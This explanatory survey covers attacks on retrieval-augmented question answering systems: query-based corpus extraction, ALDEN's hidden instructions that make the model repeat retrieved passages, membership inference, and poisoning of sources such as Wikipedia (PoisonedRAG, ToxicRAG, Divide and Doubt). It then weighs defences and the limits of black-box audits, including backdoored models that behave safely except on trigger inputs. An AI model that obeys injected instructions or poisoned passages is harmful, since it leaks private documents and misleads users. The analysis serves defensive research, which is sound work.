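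In an ideal version of this strategy, the attacker would always ask the question with the largest expected number of new documents. The study also proves that this attacker would retrieve, on average, at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best possible strategy could retrieve with the same number of queries. A real attacker can't compute that expected number, because the interface doesn't show which documents each question retrieved. The proof doesn't cover using the growth of the graph as a substitute.

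In the main experiments, each corpus was a sample of 1,000 documents, and the system retrieved ten per question. After 1,000 questions, the new method had made the system retrieve an average of 66.8% of the documents across four collections and four language models. An earlier attack based on keywords reached 46.1%, and one based on continuing from the last answer reached 9.6%. The next table shows how many questions the new method needed with Llama-3-8B.

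| Collection | Questions to reach 70% | Questions to reach 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare conversations | 568 | 2,434 |
| NFCorpus | 595 | 1,753 |
| SciDocs | 1,163 | 3,330 |
| TREC-COVID | 4,040 | not reached in 5,000 |

The last documents are much harder to reach than the first. On NFCorpus, the first 700 documents took 595 questions, or about 1.2 new documents per question. The next 200 took another 1,158, or about one new document for every six questions.

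These percentages would be far lower for a large corpus. A system that retrieves $k$ documents per question can retrieve at most $kB$ different ones in $B$ questions, so the share of a corpus of $N$ documents that the attacker reaches can't exceed

$$\frac{kB}{N}.$$

For the samples, this limit was ten times the size of the corpus. The full TREC-COVID collection has about 171,300 documents, so 1,000 questions couldn't have reached more than 5.8% of it, however well the attacker chose them.

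Coverage also counts the documents the system retrieved, not the text the attacker obtained. An answer may use only one sentence from one of ten retrieved documents. To check how useful the recovered material was, the study built substitute systems from it and asked them questions about the sampled documents. The substitutes answered 38% to 53% of the questions and declined the rest. The older keyword attack had covered 51% of SciDocs, but the substitute built from its results answered fewer than 2% of the questions.

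*ALDEN* recovers text more directly. It hides an instruction in each otherwise ordinary question that tells the language model to repeat the passages it has received. To spread its questions over the whole corpus, it extracts keywords from the replies, groups them into topics and estimates how common each topic is. It then chooses topics that are far apart in meaning and gradually shifts away from those it has already covered. With 250 questions and three passages retrieved for each, the attacker who knew the domain recovered 574 to 711 different passages, or 2.3 to 2.8 per question. The models' output matched the retrieved text almost word for word.

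That is close to the limit of 750 passages, but the figures need caution. The totals including repeats reach 1,492, which is more than three passages per question allow, so the study may count fragments of passages separately. The results also aren't comparable with the coverage percentages. The medical collection has 200,000 conversations, and if the system had indexed each one as a single passage, the 574 to 636 passages recovered would be about 0.3% of the corpus.

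### Why the attacker can't tell how much is left

The attacker faces the same uncertainty, because a question answering system rarely reveals how many documents it holds. An attacker who recovers 668 documents has two-thirds of a corpus of 1,000 but only 0.7% of a corpus of 100,000. Researchers can report coverage because they built the corpus themselves.

An attacker might try to estimate the size of the corpus from how often documents repeat, as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If two random samples of 200 documents have 40 in common, the corpus probably holds about $200 \times 200 / 40 = 1{,}000$ documents. This only works if every document is about equally likely to turn up, but retrieval favors documents that match the question. If the help desk also holds 10,000 planning records that none of the attacker's questions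 touch on, those records won't appear in either sample, and the estimate will still be 1,000.

The older keyword attack shows how misleading repeated results can be. On the TREC-COVID sample, it had reached 16.1% of the documents after 1,000 questions and 19.6% after 5,000. The additional 4,000 questions produced only about 35 new documents, so an attacker might well have concluded that few were left, although four-fifths of the corpus had not been retrieved.

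*ALDEN* stops when its estimate of the topics stabilizes, which is a sensible way to save queries. But the estimate covers only the topics the attacker has reached. The attacker can't tell from it whether there are topics that no question has retrieved, or whether a known topic has 50 documents or 5,000.

### What defences cost ordinary users

The easiest defence to add is an instruction telling the model not to repeat the retrieved passages or confirm what they contain. On medical conversations, Anderson and colleagues found that this instruction cut Llama-3-8B's correct confirmations from 95% to 9%. When they also moved the retrieved passages into the part of the prompt reserved for the operator, correct confirmations fell to zero.

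With other models, the instruction had the unwelcome side effect of making a "yes" stronger evidence that a document was in the corpus. Flan-UL2 confirmed 67% of the medical documents in the corpus instead of all of them, but the share of documents outside the corpus that it falsely confirmed fell from 61% to 2%. Before the defence, a "yes" from Flan-UL2 multiplied the odds of membership by only $1.00/0.61 \approx 1.6$. Afterwards it multiplied them by about 34.

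Anderson and colleagues didn't measure how the instruction affects honest users. The instruction forbids the model to say whether a fact appears in the retrieved text, so the model isn't allowed to answer someone who asks whether the company's manual mentions a safety rule.

False alarms are the clearest measured drawback of filtering. The GPT-4o filter flagged only 0.2% of ordinary questions while catching nearly all attempts to ask outright or use masked words. Lakera Guard flagged none of the ordinary questions from SQuAD but 12.6% of those from the medical chat service, so blocking every flagged message would reject about one in eight patient questions. Lakera Guard would still miss 95% of the natural questions written for membership inference. The crawler in *Connect the Dots* is even less conspicuous, since a language model asked to look for suspicious intent flagged only 1.07% of its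 questions.

Query rewriting protects well against masking but can help someone mapping the corpus. In tests with Llama-3-8B, it raised the crawler's average coverage from 69.0% to 74.1%, apparently because clearer queries retrieved a wider range of relevant documents. Rewriting often helps honest users for the same reason, although Naseh and colleagues found rare cases where it garbled an ordinary question.

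The number of documents retrieved affects the two kinds of attack in opposite ways. On TREC-COVID, the crawler reached about 28% of the corpus when the system retrieved five documents per question and over 60% when it retrieved 20. Retrieving fewer would slow down copying, but membership inference generally worked better with fewer documents, perhaps because the model could use the right one more easily. Users would also get answers based on less evidence, a drawback that neither study measured.

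Among the other defences *ALDEN* tested, paraphrasing questions, reordering the retrieved passages for variety and summarizing them before the model answers made little difference. Adding random noise to the document embeddings greatly reduced the leakage of personal details such as phone numbers, but only slightly reduced the number of different passages recovered. Large amounts of noise also made the system less useful. Requiring a closer match between question and passage reduced leakage too, but a strict requirement would presumably leave some legitimate questions without any passages.

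Natural questions are hard to defend against because the test relies on the system answering better when it has the document, which is why the operator put the document there. To defeat the test, the operator could make the system answer worse about documents it holds, but that would spoil the service. The operator could also try to make it answer just as well about documents it doesn't hold, but if that were possible, the system would hardly need the documents.

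### Authors looking for their own work

Some authors want to run these tests. Liu and colleagues present masking as a way to protect the rights of people who produce data, and Anderson and colleagues mention legal proceedings to prove unauthorized use. Some developers train their models only on low-risk text and keep copyrighted or sensitive material in a retrieval corpus, where tests designed to detect training data may miss it.

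An author is in a better position than most attackers. The historian knows which details in the essay appear nowhere else and can ask about those. They may also have unpublished essays on similar subjects, which are almost certainly not in the corpus, and can ask about these to measure how often the system guesses correctly. If it correctly answers 27 of 30 questions about the published essay and 6 of 30 about an unpublished one, coincidence and general knowledge are unlikely to explain the difference.

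A good result still has several possible explanations. The help desk may hold a review that quotes the essay at length, or a copy that the publisher licensed to it. If the essay is on the open web, the system may have found it through a live search and stored nothing. The model may also have learned the details in training, which could matter just as much to the author but would be a different complaint. A citation to the essay would help rule out training as the source.

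Failing to find an essay is even weaker evidence about what the system holds. The operator may have told the model not to discuss its sources, or the retriever may have missed the essay. In one of the test systems, natural questions identified only 26% of the documents at a 1% false alarm rate, so an author who found nothing there would have learned very little.

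## When the attacker knows the public source of the documents

If an assistant answers from Wikipedia, anyone can download the documents it searches. An attacker who also has the same retriever can work out in advance which passages the assistant will fetch, so the operator may never receive a suspicious query.

The argument that secrecy does little to protect such a system assumes that an attacker can copy the source and that the plausible retrievers are few and easy to obtain. If both are true, the attacker can simulate retrieval offline and needs few or no queries to the target.

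### Rehearsing retrieval on a copy

The attacker adds a draft passage $X$ to $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$, their copy of the corpus, and computes $R_k(q, \hat{\mathcal{D}} \cup \{X\})$ with their own retriever. If the copy and the retriever both match the target's, and the target ranks passages by embedding alone, the target would retrieve the same passages. In the bridge example, the attacker would learn that $X$ scores 0.70 and needs more than 0.74, a threshold they would otherwise have to estimate.

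The copy doesn't have to be perfect, because only the passages ranked near the top for a given question matter. Suppose 2% of the passages, spread evenly, have changed since the attacker downloaded them. The chance that all five of the highest-ranked passages are unchanged is $0.98^5$, or about 90%. New passages could still raise the score needed to reach the top five, so a careful attacker would aim well above that score. For questions about current events, the chance is lower than 90% because editors change those articles most.

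Getting a retriever is often easy. For example, Zou and colleagues note that the default retriever in Nvidia's ChatRTX is free to download. An attacker who doesn't know which retriever the target uses can test a draft on each plausible one, or shorten the list by fingerprinting. Embedding the documents also takes little computing. *TriShieldRAG* reports embedding the 5.2 million Wikipedia passages of HotpotQA, a standard question set, in 66 minutes.

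### Kerckhoffs's principle

Zou et al. and Edemacu et al. both cite Kerckhoffs's principle to justify tests in which the attacker has the retriever's parameters. The principle holds that a cipher's security shouldn't depend on keeping its algorithm secret. Only the key has to be secret, and users can replace a key that leaks.

A system that answers from public documents has no obvious equivalent of a cryptographic key, a secret that is easy to change. Its operator can hide the choice of retriever and the length of the passages, but must embed the whole corpus again to change either. The closest equivalent is control over who can edit the documents, and an operator who indexes a public wiki leaves that control to whoever runs the wiki.

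Under Kerckhoffs's principle, people who design or test a system should assume that the attacker has read its specification. The principle isn't evidence that real attackers have read it, or that secrecy never slows them down. It also doesn't imply that an attacker can change the system's documents, because knowing how a system works doesn't give anyone write access.

### Where a rehearsal can go wrong

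Even with the right encyclopedia and the right retriever, an attacker may be missing several details, and queries can supply only some of them.

| What the attacker may not know | Could queries settle it? |
| --- | --- |
| When the system copied the source | Largely, by asking about facts that changed on known dates |
| How it splits pages into passages | Partly, if the interface shows the passages |
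| Which pages it filters out | Partly, since a missing page can look like a badly ranked one |
| How it rewrites questions | Partly, from changes in the sources it cites |
| How a web search engine would rank a new page | Not before the page is published |
| Whether a false text would be accepted and stay up | No |

The date the corpus was copied is the easiest to find. A corpus copied on a single date should contain changes made before that date and lack later ones, so each question about a dated change can halve the remaining range. Nine questions can identify one day in a year, because $2^9 = 512$. This works only if the system answers from the corpus instead of parametric memory, and it fails if the operator updates different articles at different times.

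Passage splitting is harder to reproduce. OpenAI describes a setup with 800-token passages, where a two-sentence addition to an article would share its passage with hundreds of other words. The embedding depends on every word in the passage, so an attacker who splits the article at different points in rehearsal will get a different score.

Large systems also tend to search only part of their index to save time, so they can miss passages that an exact rehearsal would find. In *TriShieldRAG*'s tests, the fastest setting returned 72% of the true top five and the best setting 98%. These errors probably favour the attacker. If the search always finds the $n_p$ planted passages but returns only a share $r$ of the genuine ones, the planted share of what it returns is

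$$\frac{n_p}{n_p + r(k-n_p)}.$$

With one planted passage, $k = 5$ and $r = 0.72$, that is about 26% instead of 20%.

Question rewriting is a fairly weak obstacle. According to *TriShieldRAG*, PoisonedRAG still succeeded in 79% to 93% of cases in its original tests when the system paraphrased questions. An attacker can also test the attack in advance on many wordings of a question.

Web search is the biggest problem for the argument. A commercial search engine may rank pages by signals that no embedding model captures, such as links from other sites, and nobody outside the company can download its ranking system. An attacker can see how existing pages rank but cannot test a draft. The argument is therefore strong for a fixed copy of Wikipedia searched with a public embedding model, but much weaker for an assistant that searches the live web.

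### What knowing the retriever adds

Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG with and without access to the retriever's parameters. In both cases, each planted text contains a short false account written by a language model. An attacker without the parameters puts the target question in front of this account. An attacker with the parameters uses HotFlip, which uses gradients to replace tokens, to bring the opening closer to the question's embedding. The table averages the success rates over eight language models from 2024 or earlier.

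| Question set | Retriever unknown | Retriever known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| HotpotQA | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| MS-MARCO | 91.1% | 89.3% |

Over all 24 combinations of question set and model, the averages are 93.9% and 94.0%. Knowing the retriever made almost no difference.

The main reason is that the simple method already got nearly all the planted texts retrieved. The attacker planted five texts per question, and the system kept five passages. On Natural Questions, planted texts filled 96% of those places even when the attacker didn't know the retriever, so better retrieval could add very little. The optimized openings may also have slightly garbled the texts' meaning, and Zou and colleagues suspect that putting the question first makes the language model more likely to give the attacker's answer.

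Knowing the question mattered much more. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, leaving the question out of the planted texts reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 69% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 57% on MS-MARCO. On HotpotQA, omitting the question made no real difference, apparently because the false accounts already resembled the questions closely enough.

Knowing the retriever's parameters helps the attacker somewhat more in a newer attack. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also plants five passages per question. Four support the false answer, each in a different style and with a different story, which makes it harder for a filter to spot them as a group. The fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the right answer without naming that answer.

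They used the full collections of Wikipedia passages for HotpotQA and Natural Questions, 100 questions from each, and three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their success measure is stricter than Zou and colleagues' because the reply must contain the false answer and not the right one. The table shows average success for both attacks, without a defence and with two of the eight defences they tested.

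| Attack and defence | HotpotQA, retriever unknown | HotpotQA, retriever known | Natural Questions, retriever unknown | Natural Questions, retriever known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG, no defence | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Divide and Doubt, no defence | 91% | 91% | 88% | 93% |
| PoisonedRAG, TrustRAG | 2% | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Divide and Doubt, TrustRAG | 29% | 36% | 18% | 27% |
| PoisonedRAG, RAGuard | 6% | 8% | 58% | 23% |
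| Divide and Doubt, RAGuard | 64% | 68% | 81% | 85% |

TrustRAG looks for clusters of similar passages. It almost eliminated PoisonedRAG but not Divide and Doubt, whose passages are more varied. Divide and Doubt did 7 to 8 points better against TrustRAG when the attacker knew the retriever.

Knowing the retriever's parameters could also make an attack less effective. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG got past RAGuard 58% of the time without the parameters and 23% of the time with them. RAGuard removes passages with improbable wording or unusually high similarity to the question, and an opening optimized for the retriever may well have both.

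These small differences partly reflect the choice of retriever. The main tests used Contriever, which is easy to manipulate without knowing its parameters. When Chen and colleagues tested the same passages, prepared without retriever access, on an older retriever called DPR, the share that reached the top five fell from 86% to 43%, and average success fell from 59% to 41%. With a third retriever, ANCE, average success stayed at 59%. An attacker who could test passages on DPR would see the problem and could revise them before planting any, although the study didn't measure how much that would help.

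The attacker does not read the corpus in either PoisonedRAG or Divide and Doubt. The comparisons therefore measure how much it helps to know the retriever's parameters, but not how much it helps to know the public source of the documents. They suggest that a full rehearsal is often unnecessary when the attacker knows the exact question and can plant as many passages as the system retrieves.

### One false document per question

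Planting five passages for every question requires a lot of access. In *ToxicRAG*, the attacker can plant only one document per question and presents the false answer as news. The attacker acknowledges the old answer, invents events that overturned it, and attributes the new one to several authorities. The attacker then tests each draft on a separate language model and has the draft rewritten if the model doesn't give the false answer.

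Across four small language models, ToxicRAG succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA questions and 61% to 63% of MS-MARCO questions. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one document, succeeded on 22% to 46% across the three datasets. PoisonedRAG's document ranked first for 90% of Natural Questions and ToxicRAG's for only 47%, so the document's content seems to have mattered more than its rank.

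However, the corpora were tiny. The system searched only the genuine passages that the test sets list as relevant to the chosen questions, plus 100 planted documents, rather than the full collections.

| Question set | Genuine passages in the full collection | Genuine passages in the test | Planted share of the test corpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 115–127 | about 45% |
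| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 200 | 33% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 9,139 | 1% |

On Natural Questions, planted documents took up 47% of the top five on average, about the same as their share of the corpus. Many of these were probably planted for other questions and filled places that genuine passages would have taken in a full corpus. The success rates on Natural Questions and HotpotQA are therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work against all of Wikipedia. MS-MARCO is a better test, and success was lowest there. In a separate experiment with up to 100,000 genuine HotpotQA passages, success changed less with corpus size than a rival attack's did, but even the largest corpus tested had only about 2% of the full collection.

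The results also vary between runs. With what appear to be the same settings, the attack succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions in the main experiment and 71% in a later comparison of retrievers. This 17-point difference is larger than any of the attack's reported advantages over the best rival attack, which range from 0 to 11 points.

### From a test index to a live page

In all three studies, the researchers inserted the planted texts into their own index. An attacker would have to get them into the source and keep them there until the system copies it. To estimate an attacker's chance of success, we therefore have to multiply the chances of retrieval and of a changed answer by the chance that the text is present when the system copies the source, which was 1 in these experiments.

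For a moderated site, that term may be small. Suppose Wikipedia's editors remove a false edit after two days, and the system copies the encyclopedia every 30 days. An edit that appears at a random time has a 2-in-30 chance, or about 7%, of being in the copy. If a copied edit succeeds 94% of the time, the overall chance is about 6%. An attacker who knew the next copying date could raise that chance considerably. A randomly chosen date for each copy is one of the few secrets in such a system that works like a cryptographic key, because the operator can change it freely. An attacker can learn by querying the system when it made its last copy, but not when it will make the next one.

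Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. They argue that a few edits would be enough, since each planted text is short. But that estimate covers Wikipedia as a whole, and the attacker may still be unable to change the particular article that answers a chosen question. More people probably watch articles on prominent subjects, which are also the subjects many users ask about.

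Real edits also differ from the experiments in what they can change. The test attackers can only add separate passages, which have to compete with genuine ones, while a Wikipedia editor can change a passage that already ranks highly. *TriShieldRAG* describes a study of a system called RAGShield, in which changing one number in a document left its embedding almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.999. If someone changed 1931 to 1948 in the article on the bridge, the passage would rank about where it did before, and the attacker would need no knowledge of the retriever. The edit would also remove the right answer from that passage, whereas an added passage leaves it in place. The attack's success would then depend on whether other editors noticed the change.

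Anyone can publish a page on the open web without an editor's approval, but the search engine has to find it and rank it highly enough. *Divide and Doubt* and *ToxicRAG* published nothing on the web, so their success rates don't apply to public assistants. The FlippedRAG tests on ChatGPT come a little closer to this setting. They showed that text from public pages can reach the model's input, but not that a planted page changed an answer.

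To verify such a change, an investigator would ask the same question many times before the page went up, while it was in the search results, and after its removal. If the false answer appeared in none of 20 replies before, 15 of 20 during and none of 20 after, and the 15 replies cited the page, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. A single screenshot of a false answer is much weaker evidence, because the assistant might have made the same mistake without the page, or the page could have copied its claim from an assistant.

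### Filtering what the retriever returns

Many defences inspect the retrieved passages before the language model receives them. Edemacu and colleagues use the fact that a planted text often repeats words from the question and the intended answer. For a question $q$ and a retrieved passage $d$, a small language model first writes an answer $a$. The filter then computes

$$\frac{\text{occurrences in } d \text{ of words related to } q \text{ or } a}{\text{number of different words in } d}$$

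and discards the passage if the result is too high. A passage with 40 different words and 24 such occurrences scores 0.6, while one with 90 different words and 18 occurrences scores 0.2. Short, direct genuine passages could also score highly, and an attacker who knows the formula can compute it while writing.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks. One groups the retrieved passages with a second embedding model and keeps only the largest group. Another discards passages whose opening closely matches the question. An optional third gets a language model's answer without any passages, then discards passages that clearly contradict it. The table shows the results against PoisonedRAG's simple version, with the third check used sparingly or not at all.

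| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, no defence | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success, with TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answers, no attack | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Correct answers under attack, no defence | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct answers under attack, with TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |

Checking for the repeated question provided nearly all of this protection. On Natural Questions, that check alone cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 4%. An attacker who optimized the opening on the retriever didn't need to repeat the question and still succeeded 53% of the time against the first two checks. Without a defence, knowing the retriever gave that attacker only a small advantage, with a success rate of about 74% compared with 67%.

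An attacker can get much of that advantage without the retriever, though. In a separate test, an attacker who only paraphrased the question succeeded 32% of the time, and almost all the planted passages were still among the 50 retrieved. Turning on the language model check reduced the success rate to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

The language model check depends on parametric memory. Bin Munir and colleagues tried it on ten questions about events after the model's training, and it abstained on all ten. Abstaining avoids discarding good evidence, but it leaves recent facts unprotected, and these are a common reason to use retrieval. The defence as a whole also needs many passages to choose from. When the system retrieved only five, attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to unreliable grouping,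 but the attacker had planted five passages, so the system may also have retrieved no genuine ones.

The experiments used subsets of the three collections and didn't include an attacker who knows which second embedding model the defence uses. RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately, did about as well as TRIS when it had better settings than it was first given. TRIS made one language model call per question, compared with 31 to 36 for RobustRAG.

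### Three models with the same blind spot

*TriShieldRAG* also has three layers. The first screens documents as they enter the corpus, the second reorders the retrieved passages by how trustworthy they seem, and the third sends the question to three language models from different companies and compares their answers. The researchers tested it first against PoisonedRAG's original texts and then against an attacker who had read the design. This attacker gave each document an ordinary title and left out the question, but kept the false account.

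| Attack success | Natural Questions, no defence | Natural Questions, defended | HotpotQA, no defence | HotpotQA, defended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question included | 79% | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Question left out | 56% | 62% | 86% | 85% |

The first layer had relied on a single clue, whether a document repeated the question. A document that did so scored exactly 0.500, the threshold for blocking. Without the question, all 500 planted documents on Natural Questions passed. Kerckhoffs's principle calls for this kind of test, and the defence would have looked almost perfect without it.

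The defence still helped somewhat against a well-informed attacker, who would include the question against an undefended system and leave it out against this one. It lowered the attacker's best success rate from 79% to 62% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 85% on HotpotQA. An operator would have to decide whether this reduction is worth up to six language model calls per question.

Once the planted documents were in, the other layers failed together because they relied on the same retrieved passages. The researchers call this the blind spot and demonstrated it by controlling how many of the five passages were planted.

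| Planted passages out of five | Attack success | Average agreement among the three models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when they were almost always wrong. Models that read the same false passages don't make independent mistakes, even if different companies trained them. If the mistakes were independent, three models that each made the same mistake 20% of the time would all make it together only 0.8% of the time. When the models disagreed, the system discarded the least trusted passage and tried again. With no planted passages, this removed a genuine one on 11 of 100 questions, because the models had worded the same answer differently.

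RobustRAG avoids part of this problem, but it can't help much when most of the passages are planted. In Chen and colleagues' HotpotQA tests, where nearly all the retrieved passages were planted, Divide and Doubt succeeded against RobustRAG 70% of the time. Limiting how many false passages enter the corpus therefore matters more than adding models to read them.

### What a public source offers defenders

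A public source lets other people check the system too. A user who gets 1948 as the bridge's opening date can follow the citation and see in the article's edit history that the date used to be 1931. With a private corpus, only the operator could compare the versions.

Outside checkers can also use the attacker's rehearsal. They can download two dated copies of the source, run the same public retriever and language model on each, and ask both the same questions. If an answer changes, comparing the retrieved passages shows which edits might be responsible. The rebuilt system doesn't need to match the target exactly, because a person can investigate the suspicious changes it finds. This method won't work for a proprietary web ranking, where an outsider can check only the pages the assistant cites.

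A simpler option is for operators to wait before using new edits. If editors usually remove false edits within two days, a system that ignores edits less than a week old would avoid most of them, even when the attacker knows the copying date. Users would get older information, so an operator might accept recent edits for news but not for the opening dates of bridges.

Comparing old and new versions can't establish which one is true, because genuine corrections also look like sudden changes and ToxicRAG presents its false answers as updates. According to *TriShieldRAG*, RAGShield extracts numerical claims and checks them against several other sources and a calendar of when legitimate updates are due. This should work well for figures such as tax allowances, which change on a known schedule, but less well for a fact that appears in only one place, or in several places that all copied it from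 Wikipedia.

Public records also help after an attack. Tran and colleagues treat tracing a wrong answer to the responsible source as a separate stage of defence. On a wiki, an investigator who finds the false passage can usually see when it was added and by which account, then check that account's other edits. Removing the passage from the source doesn't remove it from systems that have already copied it, so each operator has to update or correct its own corpus.

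## What queries cannot settle

Some facts about a question answering system stay hidden however carefully an outsider chooses the questions. A fact may not affect any reply, several explanations may fit the same reply, or the system may have changed since it replied.

### Two systems with the same answers

Queries cannot distinguish a document that is missing from the collection from one that the system never retrieves. For example, two help desks might have the same retriever, language model and instructions, and the same documents except for the historian's essay about the ferry, which only the first one holds. If the essay never ranks in the top-k for any question an outsider asks, both models receive the same passages and, apart from chance, give the same answers.

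More questions don't help unless one of them retrieves the essay. Otherwise, any set of replies is equally likely from either help desk, so the replies don't change the odds that a given help desk holds the essay. Choosing each question based on the last reply doesn't help either, because identical replies lead the outsider to the same next question.

The historian could try to retrieve the essay by quoting it, but this fails if the file is a scan without readable text or if only staff accounts can search it. An unretrieved document still matters to someone who has asked the operator to delete it, and it may turn up later if the operator raises $k$ or removes the passages that outranked it.

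*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models that behave exactly like a safe model except on certain trigger inputs. Suppose the triggers are scattered at random and make up a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. A tester who sends $m$ queries then has at most an $m\varepsilon$ chance of hitting one, even if each query is based on earlier answers, because the answers give no hint of where the triggers are until the tester hits one. With one trigger per million inputs and 1,000 queries, the chance is at most 0.1%.

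Real failures usually follow patterns that can guide a search. They often cluster around a topic or a kind of wording, which is why Xian and colleagues succeeded more often with names close to the right answer than with random ones. The $m\varepsilon$ limit describes the worst case, in which nothing connects one failure to another.

### What a thousand correct answers show

Testers who have no hints can draw questions at random. If the system fails on a share $p$ of questions, the chance that $n$ random questions reveal no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

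$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Srivastava gives the same relation in the other direction: finding a failure of rate $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\eta$ takes about $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ random queries.

| Random questions without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 30,000 |
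| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. The same clean record could come from a system that never fails or from one that fails 3,000 times in a million queries.

The bound also holds only if the test questions come from the same mix that users will ask. Suppose the help desk fails on every question in Welsh, and one in 2,000 questions in the test mix is in Welsh. A test of 1,000 questions would have about a 61% chance of containing no Welsh. If the company opens an office in Wales and a fifth of all questions are then in Welsh, the failure rate will be 20%, nearly 70 times the bound. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that developers test mostly in clear weather and then sell to someone who lives where it snows.

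An attacker chooses which questions to send. If one wording in a million makes the system wrongly say that the bridge opened in 1948, an attacker who finds that wording can send it every time. The average failure rate across wordings is still one in a million, but it doesn't measure how hard that wording is to find.

Some failures may be impossible to find by any practical search. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide behaviour in a classifier so that no efficient program could find it through queries alone.

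### Why a wrong answer doesn't reveal its cause

Finding a failure does not show what caused it. Suppose the help desk answers 1948 when the bridge opened in 1931. The retriever may have missed both correct passages, A and B. It may have returned A together with the false passage X, and the model followed X. The model may have received only correct passages but answered with a wrong date from its parametric memory. Or the model may have produced the wrong date by chance and would answer 1931 on the next run.

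An error can also have more than one cause. If the retriever misses the right passages and the model then relies on incorrect information from its training, fixing either problem would have prevented the error.

Chance enters because most services pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how far the choice favours the likeliest token. If only two answers are possible and their logits differ by $g$, the chance of getting the less likely one is

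$$\frac{1}{1+e^{g/T}}.$$

With $g = 1$, that is 27% at a temperature of 1, 12% at 0.5 and almost zero at 0.1. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that the logits fluctuate between identical requests because a server processes each request in a batch with other users' requests and may send the next one to different hardware. When two answers are nearly tied, a tiny fluctuation can change which one the system returns.

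The next table shows which further observations would separate the possible causes of the wrong date.

| Added observation | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same question asked 20 times | Chance from stable causes | Which stable cause is responsible |
| Citations | A false source from a wrong memory, if the reply cites a page that gives 1948 | Whether the model relied on that page, and what else it received |
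| The retrieved passages | Failed retrieval (A and B are missing), conflict (A and X are both there) and memory (A is there and no passage gives 1948) | Why retrieval failed, or why the model didn't follow A |
| Logs of search queries, rankings and model versions | A badly rewritten question from a bad ranking, and an update from chance | Why the model preferred one date to the other |

Repeated runs are the easiest of these tests, but their results need careful interpretation. If 1948 appears in three of 20 replies, chance plays a part, though it may affect the system's search query as well as the final wording. If 1948 appears in all 20, the cause is probably stable, but a system that gives 1948 only 86% of the time would still give it in all 20 replies about 5% of the time.

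An outsider who had the retrieved passages and the name of the language model could run the same model on passage A alone. If the output is still 1948, the error doesn't require passage X.

Asking a question answering system why it gave a wrong date does not reliably reveal the cause. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. They also point out that queries don't let anyone study a system's components separately. For example, a filter that blocks certain questions or replaces certain answers looks from outside like part of the model.

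### Findings have dates

Even a well-explained failure is evidence only about the system as it was when it was tested. On January 29, 2026, Together AI, which runs other developers' models for customers, redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) also describes 2025 faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's replies. The faults went unnoticed for weeks, though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

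A RAG system can change even if its language model doesn't, because its operator may add documents, replace the retriever or edit the instructions. If a wording that produced 1948 in March produces 1931 in June, someone may have fixed the problem, or a new document may have pushed passage X out of the top-k. The June answer doesn't make the March finding wrong, but a useful record of that finding would include the date, the exact question, the number of repetitions and any sources the system showed.

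### Tests for a changed model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the detection of changes as a comparison of two samples. The tester collects replies to a fixed set of prompts at two times and asks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Their best test counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the average counts for pairs within each sample, and $b$ is the average for pairs with one reply from each, the statistic is

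$$w_1 + w_2 - 2b.$$

Suppose 50-token replies match at 30 positions on average when they come from the same sample, but at only 24 when they come from different samples. The statistic is $30 + 30 - 2 \times 24 = 12$, while an unchanged model should give a value near zero. The tester decides whether 12 is large by shuffling the replies into two random groups many times and checking how often the statistic is 12 or more.

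In simulations with about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test detected typical alterations with a median probability of 77.4%. The first sample can also come from a trusted copy of the model. In summer 2024, a comparison with trusted copies flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. *You've Changed* (2025) instead compares linguistic features of the two samples, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test for differences between distributions.

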